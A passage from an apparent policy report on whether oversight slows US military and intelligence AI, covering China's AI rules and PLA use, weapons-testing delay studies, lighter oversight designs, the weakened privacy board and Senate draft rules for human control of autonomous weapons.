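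Reuters reported in October 2025 that several PLA purchasing notices from that year mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms company Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that ran on it. DeepSeek gives its models away, as Meta did with the Llama model that PLA-linked researchers adapted for military intelligence in 2024. A PLA unit can therefore download a model without buying it, and may leave no purchasing record.

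The Pentagon wrote in its latest annual report on the Chinese military, from December 2025, that progress on language models had narrowed China's gap with the United States. It listed PLA investments in drones, intelligence analysis, decision support and cyber operations, but such a list does not show how well the systems work or how many units use them.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews 59 articles by Chinese military scholars. The scholars worried about poor data, insecure networks, too few good sensors, weak testing and commanders who would not trust the software. American officials describe some of the same problems in their own military.

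In January 2025, Timothy Heath of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, argued more broadly that the Communist Party runs the PLA mainly to protect its own rule. He wrote that the party's methods, such as making commanders share authority with political officers, reduce the army's ability to fight. If he is right, good software will help the PLA less than it would help a more flexible force. Other analysts give more weight to China's rapid production of ships, missiles and drones, which these political controls have not prevented.

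These sources could understate Chinese military AI because the most sensitive contracts are secret, and a scholar who wants money for better data has a reason to make the data sound bad. Most of the articles Bresnick read were also written before Chinese companies had strong language models. The sources could equally overstate it, because a supplier may call ordinary software AI to sell it, and an arms company's demonstration is advertising. The evidence shows broad interest and many small purchases, but not whether the PLA is ahead of or behind the American military in using AI.

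### A more alarmed view

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, gave senators a more worried account in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) warned of "personalized warfare", in which AI helps a military find and kill particular people. His example was Israel's first-night strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in 2025. He thought countries that mastered these methods would have enormous advantages.

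Feith was alarmed mainly by how China obtains American technology. He cited an estimate that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, 660,000, was about a third of China's total AI computing power. He also described subsidiaries of Chinese companies buying the newest chips through a gap in American rules, and Chinese laboratories copying American models through distillation. According to a Reuters report he cited, one server company's customers included two universities close to the PLA.

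Yet in his view America had a large advantage over China and was being careless with it. He told senators that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited a forecast that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

His testimony supports stricter export controls, but he drew no conclusion about exempting American agencies from oversight. He asked for more oversight of the Commerce Department and described the contest as one between governments with checks and balances and those without.

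When the United States allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that a country that put the AI race above everything else would not refuse the better chip. Feith suggested that some officials wanted to force companies to use Huawei's chips, while others might be holding out for Nvidia's newest ones or already getting better chips in other ways. Both explanations fit the refusal, so it is weak evidence of whether China is racing.

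### China's rules for civilian AI

China regulates civilian AI, contrary to the claim that it leaves AI unregulated. The government issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media such as deepfakes in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and file the model with the internet regulator. Companies had completed this process for more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

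Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, explains that a company seeking approval must ask its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from subversion of the state to age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". Companies must screen their training data in a similar way. At first, some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

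Sheehan mainly argues that China largely caught up with the United States during the four years when it had the world's most burdensome AI rules. He credits researchers, money and computing power for this, not the rules. He adds that Chinese regulators wrote narrow rules, revised them quickly and learned from frequent meetings with companies.

His example disproves the strong version of the economic argument, that a country which regulates AI companies must fall behind. It doesn't show that the rules didn't slow China down, because nobody knows how fast China would have moved without them. The largest lag on Epoch's index, 14 months, came in May 2024, less than a year after the generative AI rules took effect. But most of that lag probably reflects how good OpenAI's GPT-4 was, since American companies had trouble catching up to it too. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 kept the top score for roughly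 a year.

The usual reply to Sheehan is that China's rules are about censorship. He agrees that they began that way, though they now also cover psychological harm to users and job losses. But the rules' purpose hardly matters for measuring delay, because a company that waits three months for a test loses the same amount of time whether the test is political or about safety.

A stronger reply is that the rules do not bind the army or the security services. The 2023 measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Internal military systems therefore fall outside the measures, which do not mention the military. Two older laws, the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the Data Security Law of 2021, explicitly left the protection of military networks and military data to separate rules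 from the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA.

China therefore has something close to its own scope exclusion. Under the rules as written, the PLA could use a new commercial model while its developer was still waiting for permission to offer it to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that if American caution ever depended on China acting likewise, "the reciprocity had already been there". That is a fair answer to an American AI company that objects to regulation, but the claim is too strong when applied to military and intelligence AI.

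### Controls on China's own agencies

The PLA has internal oversight in a broad sense. New regulations on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022, and the Central Military Commission has its own audit office and anti-corruption investigators. But these inspectors answer to the commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and no independent court, opposition party or free press can examine their work. China has also published no detailed rules on how the PLA must test or approve AI.

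Some of these controls cause delay. After investigators found widespread corruption in weapons purchasing, China postponed or cancelled major contracts, and the revenue of its largest arms companies fell by 10% in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The investigations were not oversight of AI, and nobody has shown how much they slowed AI projects. But they do show that China, the rival in the competition argument, also faces bureaucratic delay.

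The constraint claim is much stronger for the police and intelligence services. A 2017 law requires Chinese companies and citizens to support intelligence work. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang and found that it flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or not talking to their neighbours. The White House's statement in NSPM-11 that competitors have little regard for civil liberties is well supported here. Its statement about human oversight is harder to check, because outsiders do not know how much control PLA officers keep over their systems.

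China's freedom to watch its own citizens does not necessarily give it a military advantage. A system that flags people in Xinjiang may provide useful data and experience with cameras, but it will not help a missile find a ship.

### China's diplomatic statements

Chinese diplomats have supported limits on military AI for years, usually in terms that would constrain China little. In 2018 they backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They also defined such weapons narrowly, as ones that nobody can stop once they have started, which few militaries would want to build. In a 2021 position paper, China called for human control of weapons and for restraint by the major powers.

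In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China has been less willing to join wider agreements. It supported a general call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague in 2023 but declined to endorse a more detailed document in Seoul the next year. At the following summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the declaration.

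Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

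These statements are weak evidence of restraint, since China has accepted no inspections and the Soviet Union violated a signed treaty on biological weapons for nearly two decades. They also concern operators' control of weapons, not outside oversight. Still, they count a little against the claim that China rejects all limits, and they give American officials something specific to ask about. For example, the two governments could tell each other how they test autonomous weapons before use, without revealing how the weapons work.

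## Whether oversight slows military and intelligence AI

Officials who argue that oversight slows down military AI could prove it from their own agencies' files, which they could not do for a claim about the Chinese army.

The most direct proof that oversight causes delay would be records of when a team asked for approval, when it got an answer, and whether the system was otherwise ready in the meantime. Readiness matters because a three-month review adds no delay if the supplier is a year late anyway. Officials could also list useful systems that reviewers refused, or that developers abandoned because they expected a refusal. Or they could compare similar programmes with and without oversight, though exempt programmes are often smaller or more urgent and might have been faster regardless.

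Nobody seems to have published data on whether oversight slows military AI as a whole. The public evidence consists of audits, an incomplete count of autonomous weapons under review, and several studies of conventional weapons. The conventional weapons studies contain the best figures, but they are only indirectly about AI.

### What auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists six problem areas that officials at the Pentagon and several civilian agencies told auditors made AI hard to buy: access to experts, protection of government data and intellectual property, slow purchasing procedures, requirements and contract terms, testing, and pricing.

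Most of these problems have little to do with oversight, and even the testing problem is not clearly a result of it. GAO mentions worries that vendors train models on flawed data and that models get worse over time, which suggests that agencies struggle to test enough, not that they test too much. The interviews don't establish which problem caused the longest delays. The agencies had not regularly collected lessons from past purchases, which might have helped them find out.

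A 2022 GAO review of AI for weapons also described a shortage of usable training data and skilled staff, and an exemption from oversight would not provide either.

Security accreditation is a more plausible source of harmful delay. Before software can run on a military network, an official must accept the risk that somebody will break into it, and developers often complain about the wait. But this is a cybersecurity rule, so an exemption from AI rules would leave it in place. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2020 that teams working on AI had not consistently applied the required security controls, so the rules may have delayed some projects less than full compliance would have.

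GAO has found some support for the delay claim. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO concluded that testing problems were part of the reason new weapons reached troops late. It made 13 recommendations, including that the armed forces involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven and rejected one. Eight months later, according to members of Congress, it had not carried out any of them.

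The closest comparison between heavily and lightly overseen programmes comes from the "middle tier", a fast track for prototypes and weapons that the military wants within a few years. In February 2026, the Pentagon's independent testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Yet of the 16 rapid prototyping efforts that GAO assessed in two successive years, six had postponed their operational demonstrations, according to a summary on SeaWaves. Light oversight evidently does not guarantee speed, but the office may have overseen some of those 16, and nobody knows how late they would have been on the ordinary route.

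Late testing can also result from other delays in a program. Army Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the MQ-25, an uncrewed Navy aircraft, would enter service two and a half years late and finish its first operational tests 26 months late. Those two figures alone are not enough to establish whether testing delayed the aircraft or was itself delayed by problems with the aircraft.

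### Reviews of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, which could slow them down, but it apparently caused no delay for more than six years. In March 2019, DefenseScoop reported, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a Congressional Research Service report from the same year that also identified none.

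A review can still affect programmes that never enter it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the old directive did not explain how to start a review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the process "incredibly rigorous" and said that, contrary to a common belief, the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. A developer who believed in the ban, or who couldn't find out whom to ask, might have settled for a less capable design.

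That would be a real drawback, although nobody has counted such cases. Clear instructions would remove much of it without ending the review. The 2023 revision provided some instructions, along with a working group to answer developers' questions.

Since then the Pentagon has not said how many reviews it has done. An official told DefenseScoop in August 2023 that reviews under the new version had started but that the details were classified. Congress may know more, because the defense secretary must report to it every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. If those reports include dates, a few committees, but not the public, can use them to check whether the reviews cause delays.

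### Why conventional weapons run late

The best figures come from the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. By law, it must approve the operational test plan of every programme on its oversight list.

DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) covers 115 programmes that had slipped by at least six months and had a full-rate production decision after 2000. The office chose them from the 320 on its list and left out a small number of classified cases. The delays ranged from six months to 15 years, and most had more than one cause.

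| Cause of delay | Programmes, out of 115 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance problems discovered in testing | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Problems in carrying out the tests | 26 | 23% |

All 26 programmes that had problems carrying out tests also had at least one other cause of delay. The Navy had the most trouble with testing, often because a ship or target was not available.

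DOT&E concluded that delays usually come from the faults that testing uncovers, not from the testing itself. This is partly a matter of definition, because without testing many of the 87 weapons would have reached the troops sooner, faults included. An official who believes the country is in a race might prefer that. The study shows that testing led most of these programmes to discover a problem they had to fix, but it doesn't show that testing took no time.

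The office was also judging its own work. Inside Defense noted that the study could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over the office's independence. The sample contains only late programmes, so it can't show how much time testing adds to a typical one.

A late approval does not always delay a weapon's delivery to troops. The Reaper drone's full-rate production decision slipped by more than seven years, but DOT&E recorded that deliveries were unaffected. Measuring delay in months therefore requires checking what users were waiting for.

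People outside the office have mostly agreed with it. After programme managers complained about excessive testing, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer commissioned an independent assessment in 2011. The assessment found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned cost or time, according to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). ExecutiveGov reports that seven of 40 late programmes had delays related to testing. The stronger claim that testing was never a principal cause of delays comes from a memo by DOT&E's director.

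GAO's own study is harder to dismiss because the critics chose the cases. GAO asked the armed services to identify programmes that had been in serious disputes with DOT&E, and they named 42 of the 454 that the office had overseen in five years. GAO looked closely at ten of these and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in every one, although military officials thought some of the tests it wanted were unnecessary. Three disputes had considerable effects on cost or schedule. Two, over the F-35 fighter and a new version of a Navy destroyer, involved hundreds of millions of dollars in additional costs. The third was about whether to defer survivability tests on an aircraft carrier by several years to protect its deployment schedule.

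DOT&E's oversight therefore did cause serious delays, but seldom. But these programmes were mainly ships, aircraft, missiles and radios, and many took a decade or more to develop. A few months of testing would matter much more for software that is out of date in a year.

### The cuts to the testing office

In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth (2025) ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within seven days. The office had 100 to 200 contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

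Hegseth gave two reasons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, and he wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that affected the military's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly. He did not name a weapon that DOT&E had delayed or mention a foreign rival, so the memo contains the delay claim but not the competition argument.

In June 2025 Senator Mark Kelly asked Hegseth whether the real reason was DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the planned missile shield. Hegseth denied it and said the armed services and military commands had identified "years and years of delays" from redundant decision-making (Global Defence Technology's *Test subject* quotes the exchange).

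The Pentagon has apparently not published the internal review. In August 2026 members of both armed services committees wrote to Hegseth that, as of May, his department had provided no justification for the reorganisation. They asked which studies informed the decision and who calculated the savings (U.S. Senate, 2026). The signatories are not neutral, since they want him to reverse the cuts, but he could easily answer their questions if the studies exist.

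GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows 89 authorised civilian positions just before the memo, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. The lawmakers give a starting figure of 126, also from GAO. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though not only because of the cuts. Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and that DOT&E decided others no longer needed its oversight.

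If the office had been causing long delays, the programmes it oversees should have sped up after the May 2025 cuts. Nobody has published approval times from before and after, and one year would be too short to judge most weapons. The cuts may have slowed some work. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and the end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. However, GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

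The Pentagon proposed cutting DOT&E's budget by two-thirds in its 2026 budget request, according to Arms Control Today, while the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to expand the office's duties. The committee's draft defence bill would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt. By the end of July, the lawmakers wrote, the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what testing finds.

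### When waiting does harm

Some delays are well documented, including MI5's three-month median for new datasets and the Dutch services' difficulty in following hackers from server to server.

Defence against drones may be a third example. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, writes that the Pentagon has historically been slow to approve buying and fielding counter-drone equipment, and that unauthorised drones were increasingly flying over American bases. In November 2026 Hegseth told officials to record every delay or denial of a request to use this equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force.

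This argument is mainly about threats, but the order could produce the records that are missing elsewhere. The order's weakness is that it counts every refusal as a harm. If an official turns down a jammer because it would disrupt a nearby airport, the log will record the risk of inaction but not any accident the refusal prevented.

Even a short delay can matter for AI because the models change quickly. Suppose a company releases a better model every six months. A military that adopts each one immediately will be using a model that is three months old on average. If a review adds three months each time, the average age doubles to six months. The same review would add only 2.5% to the schedule of a destroyer that takes ten years to build.

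A three-month wait would also use up much of the four-to-eight-month lead American models had over Chinese ones in 2026, if the Chinese military adopted its own country's models immediately. That is a big assumption, given the troubles Chinese military scholars describe.

The delay can also recur, because Directive 3000.09 requires testers to evaluate a weapon again when machine learning changes how it operates. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated six months after officials write it. The studies of ships and missiles offer little reassurance about repeated delays, because those programmes rarely had to repeat the whole process several times a year.

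### When systems fail in the field

The Patriot air defence system illustrates both dangers. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. GAO traced the failure to a tiny rounding error in the software's time calculation. After 100 hours of continuous operation, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place.

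The Army had not expected anyone to run a battery for so long. A long enough test would probably have exposed the fault. But programmers had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack, so delivering it faster could also have saved those soldiers.

Operational tests in 2002 showed that a newer version of the Patriot missile system did not meet all of its main performance requirements. The Army used it in Iraq the next year. It performed well against simple Iraqi missiles, as expected from the tests, but Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, does not say whether the shortfalls from 2002 caused those deaths. The Army later changed the software to address problems found in both the tests and the war.

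Here the testers had done their job, but commanders still had to decide whether an imperfect defence was better than none, and it may well have been. Testing a weapon before deployment can be useful even if it doesn't block the weapon, because commanders can learn where they need to keep tighter control over it.

Testing only the software can miss problems in the data it uses. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. The military was using AI to help identify targets, but NOTUS does not establish that AI selected the school. Even an excellent model would give dangerous advice if its list of buildings were years old, so somebody has to check the data too, and keep checking it after the system enters service.

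Such failures can help a rival. Senator Gallego warned in his June letter, quoted by DefenseScoop, that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to restrict American access to its bases. He also warned that adversaries might cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

### Records the public cannot see

Intelligence agencies have no public counterpart to DOT&E's study of delays, and the British figures cover datasets, not finished AI systems. An agency may have lost a vital source while waiting for approval, or avoided a serious mistake because someone refused to approve a system, but either event would normally stay classified.

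The Senate committee's draft bill would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous systems and military AI. Officials could use it with Hegseth's log of delays to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from not waiting, at least for counter-drone weapons. The log has already been ordered, but the repository still needs Congress to pass the bill.

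## Whether oversight can be kept without the delay or disclosure

The competition argument's fourth premise is that no lighter form of oversight would avoid the delay or disclosure that full oversight causes. This premise was false for British training data and for MKULTRA, because lighter arrangements were available in both cases. Governments have set up several such arrangements for secret work. Some save time and others protect secrets, but all have failed at some point.

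### Six lighter designs

| Design | How it works | Cost it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared review | Legislators or inspectors with security clearances read the files | Disclosure, and also delay if they read them after the agency has acted |
| Closed court | A judge hears secret evidence and issues a secret ruling | Disclosure |
| Emergency use | The agency acts at once and seeks approval within days | Delay |
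| Reported waiver | An official lifts a rule and has to tell somebody outside the programme | Delay |
| Delayed publication | The agency releases records once they are of little use to a rival | Disclosure |
| Expiry date | An exemption ends unless the legislature renews it | Delay, until the date arrives |

A security clearance lets legislators see secret files but does not help them understand the contents. In July 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney briefed a few members of Congress on a secret programme of wiretapping without court orders. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to Cheney the same day that he felt unable to evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. Inspectors have more time and staff, but the CIA's own inspectors missed the MKULTRA drug tests in 1957 because almost nothing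 about the tests was written down.

Judges in a closed court usually hear only from the government and depend on it for the facts. In 2011, Judge John Bates of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the National Security Agency had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year under Section 702. He wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted substantially misdescribing a major collection programme. Since 2015 the court has been able to hear from outside lawyers in difficult cases. Even so, its judges approved all four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, and the Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. A closed court can also be slow, although the surveillance court saves time under Section 702 by approving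 procedures once a year instead of individual targets.

Emergency powers that let agencies act before getting approval fail if the approval never follows. US surveillance law gives the government seven days to apply to the court after it starts surveillance in an emergency. The FBI used a looser arrangement between 2003 and 2006, when it sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters" asking for records immediately and often promising that subpoenas would follow. The inspector general found that many of the requests were not made in emergencies and that the FBI had often not asked prosecutors for the subpoenas. Approval afterwards suits data collection much better than weapons because, unlike an air strike, a wrongly obtained phone record can be deleted.

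The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The notice must be unclassified and state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, but sensitive details can go in a classified annex. The Pentagon does not have to wait for a reply, so the duty causes almost no delay.

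But the duty covers only waivers. If officials rewrote the directive so that fewer weapons needed review, they would have fewer waivers to report. Congress had partly addressed this two years earlier by requiring a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The waiver notices don't have much of a record yet, but older reports by agencies' privacy and civil liberties officials are not encouraging. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center told Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, that these were often "sanitized reports with little detail".

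Delayed publication can come too late to affect a decision. Bates's ruling became public in August 2013, almost two years after he wrote it and two months after Edward Snowden's leaks about the agency. Delayed publication also depends on somebody keeping the files, and Helms did not keep MKULTRA's. The delay has one advantage for AI, which is that a rival can learn little about an agency's current model from test results for the one it replaced two years ago, unless the two share a weakness.

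An expiry date makes supporters of an exemption argue for it again. Congress made 56 changes to Section 702 when it renewed the law in 2024, according to CyberScoop's surveillance news page, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB)*. But as the next deadline approached, supporters and critics disagreed about how to interpret the numbers. A deadline can force a debate without producing the evidence to settle it, and legislators can avoid the debate by attaching the renewal to a must-pass bill.

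### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, argues that AI makes oversight harder. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, which draws on her book of the same name, she describes opaque algorithms inside agencies whose work is already secret. The public relies on Congress, courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers to check such agencies on its behalf. If the officials who use an AI system cannot fully explain its output, they cannot fully explain it to these overseers either.

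When a judge has to decide whether a surveillance target is a foreign agent, an analyst can list the facts and answer questions about them. If the analyst relied on a model that gave the person a score of 0.93, the judge needs to know how often people with that score turn out to be foreign agents, and can only learn that from good test records. Approval of a system is also less informative if the supplier changes the model a month later. Whistleblowers have to recognise that something is wrong, and a slightly raised error rate is harder to recognise than a forged document.

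In an essay for the Miller Center, Deeks writes that some agencies and officials, including their lawyers, know relatively little about technology and are therefore less able to test whether an AI system respects legal rules. She adds that secrecy can make a policy worse because fewer people help develop it, and that officials may "double down on fruitless tools". Such mistakes also matter for competition with China, because an agency that spends three years on a model that does not work loses more time than most reviews would take.

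AI also makes some oversight easier. An inspector can rerun a stored model on a decision from last year with one fact changed, and can do so thousands of times in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a human analyst. For this to work, the agency has to keep the model, the input data and the test results, and give the inspector access to them. It can do this without publishing anything, and most of it does not delay deployment.

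Deeks has proposed that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI by statute. If Congress does not, she would have several agencies review such uses together, as they reportedly do for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. A joint review would keep the details secret and bring in people from outside the programme. But it would take time, and the reviewers would all still work for the president.

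*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviewed Deeks's book while agencies were rushing to add AI to mostly classified work. The main attempt at government-wide safeguards for that work was less than a year old, and critics had already made a version of Deeks's argument against it.

### Biden's rules stayed inside the executive branch

When Biden issued NSM-25 in October 2024, Deeks told Just Security that it did "not appear to contemplate external oversight". Agencies had to send several reports to the president or the national security adviser, but none to Congress. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, objected that the intelligence community would run its own waiver process, which she compared to "grading its own homework". Patel noted that agencies had to publish only the total number of waivers. Privacy and civil liberties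 officials also had to give the scope, justification and evidence for every waiver in their annual reports, but Patel was waiting to see how much information would become public in practice. She added that outsiders could not tell which programmes came under these rules and which under the civilian ones.

Among the policy's critics, Deeks gave the administration "significant credit", and Patel commended it for taking on the subject. The critics objected that nobody outside the executive branch could check whether agencies followed the policy.

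If agencies had sent Congress their waivers and approval dates, legislators could have checked Trump's 2026 complaint that the old rules had slowed adoption. Instead, the administration that wanted to repeal the rules controlled nearly all the evidence of how they had affected adoption.

### The privacy board with one member

Patel suggested in 2024 that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could review national security AI from outside the agencies, or serve as a template for a body that would. The five-seat board was already examining the subject. Its members and staff have security clearances, so they can read secret files and publish what is safe to release. In 2014 it produced the first comprehensive review of the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance, according to Reason, and confirmed much of what Snowden had revealed.

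In January 2025, three months after Patel's suggestion, President Trump removed the board's three members appointed by Democratic presidents. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a Republican appointee, remained. In May, a federal judge ruled the removals unlawful, but the board still had one member in April 2026.

The board had lost its quorum before. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) describes members hurrying to finish classified reports, including a "deep dive" on the CIA, before two of them left. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* says the later loss of quorum stopped the board from issuing a report on airport facial recognition that had taken several years.

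The board has kept working in a reduced form. It followed its November 2025 report on the FBI's open-source tools with one on Section 702 in April 2026. PCLOB's *Events and Press* describes the board's continuing role in the agreement that lets companies send personal data from the EU to the United States. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Senator Wyden's response to the April report: "No one should fall for it." A spokesperson answered that these were professional staff reports, which the board could issue under rules its members adopted in October 2024, while they still had a quorum.

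In 2023, a three-to-two majority of the board recommended that searches for Americans' messages require court approval, with Williams in the minority. By 2026, no member remained who could have written a dissent, though the staff may well have done careful work. A cleared reviewer can protect secrets, but its existence can still depend on the president whose agencies it reviews.

### The AI commission's records

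The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, worked mostly in private in its first year. Congress had created it in 2018 and given it $10 million from the Pentagon's budget, and in 2021 it warned that China could overtake the United States. According to EPIC, a privacy group that sued the commission, none of its full or working-group meetings in that first year were open to the public.

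EPIC began asking for records in February 2019. The Pentagon refused to speed up EPIC's request because EPIC had "not clearly demonstrated" how the information would lose its value, according to a court opinion published by Justia. EPIC sued in September. Judge Trevor McFadden declined to order immediate disclosure, and the commission published its interim report in November.

McFadden ruled for EPIC the next month, holding that the commission was an agency and had to follow the Freedom of Information Act. The commission's lawyers had relied on exemptions for the president's staff, according to *Transparency for Military AI*, while EPIC cited a 1990 ruling about a similar body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. McFadden compared the government to "a stranger offering candy to a child" because it had invited him not to read the law literally (EPIC, 2019). In June 2020 he ruled that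 the open-meetings law applied as well. Bodies covered by that law must make their records public "even absent a request", Law&Crime reported.

The dispute was therefore about which laws covered the commission, not whether publication would help China. The documents that came out were mostly unremarkable. One, described in EPIC (2020), was a report on best practices for advisory commissions that did not mention transparency or public participation. A more interesting release was a set of slides on Chinese technology from May 2019, which the writer Naomi Klein drew attention to in 2020. The slides linked China's progress to loose regulation and the state's demand for surveillance. They contained an early form of the constraint claim, almost two years before the commission's final report, and the public could read them only because of the lawsuit.

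The commission held public meetings after the second ruling and delivered its final report in March 2021. The two sides settled that July, according to EPIC (2021). Nobody seems to have shown that the meetings or records helped a rival. This is only modest evidence that such openness is safe, because both laws allow the government to withhold classified material and the commission gave advice rather than running weapons or spy programmes. Still, a body concerned with Chinese competition was able to work openly after insisting that the law did not require it to.

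A similar dispute began in September 2026 over the government's secret reviews of powerful commercial AI models. Protect Democracy told a court in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records it wanted was "measured in weeks", because Congress was about to decide on related legal protections and new models were already under review. EPIC needed almost ten months to win its first ruling. Open-records law can reveal how officials reached a decision, but often too late to inform the next one.

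### The Senate's draft rules for military AI

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write oversight of military AI into the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The text largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Arms Control Today reports that the draft also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons.

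The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The text published by Senator Coons (2026) would apply this requirement to any deployed system that shows "unintended or illegal behavior". Systems would also need a fail-safe that permits manual control and records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The committee added a repository for failures and near misses, and a ban on using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would also turn the reviews under Directive 3000.09 into law, so the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive them as policy.

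Most of these duties would avoid the delay and disclosure cited in the competition argument. Engineers would build in the controls and logs during development, and officials could keep the logs classified. A drone-defence system could still fire without waiting for permission, as long as someone could stop it. The reviews would still take time, but the committee would only be keeping a step that already exists.

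The targeting records would address half of Deeks's problem. After a mistaken strike on a school, investigators could see which list of buildings the software had used and how old the list was. They would probably learn less from the "logic", because the calculations inside a large neural network do not give a reason a person can read. The records would be most useful if investigators could also rerun the system with corrected data.

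An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) called the provision a step forward but warned that without "accompanying accountability mechanisms" it might preserve only the appearance of human control. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban using the technology to monitor, track or profile individuals in the United States, but Arms Control Today found its surveillance protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

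In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for such rules, criticises the House draft for speeding up deployment without strengthening human control. According to MeriTalk, the House draft did include a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so both chambers were at least considering some record of failures.

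#### Where the bill stands

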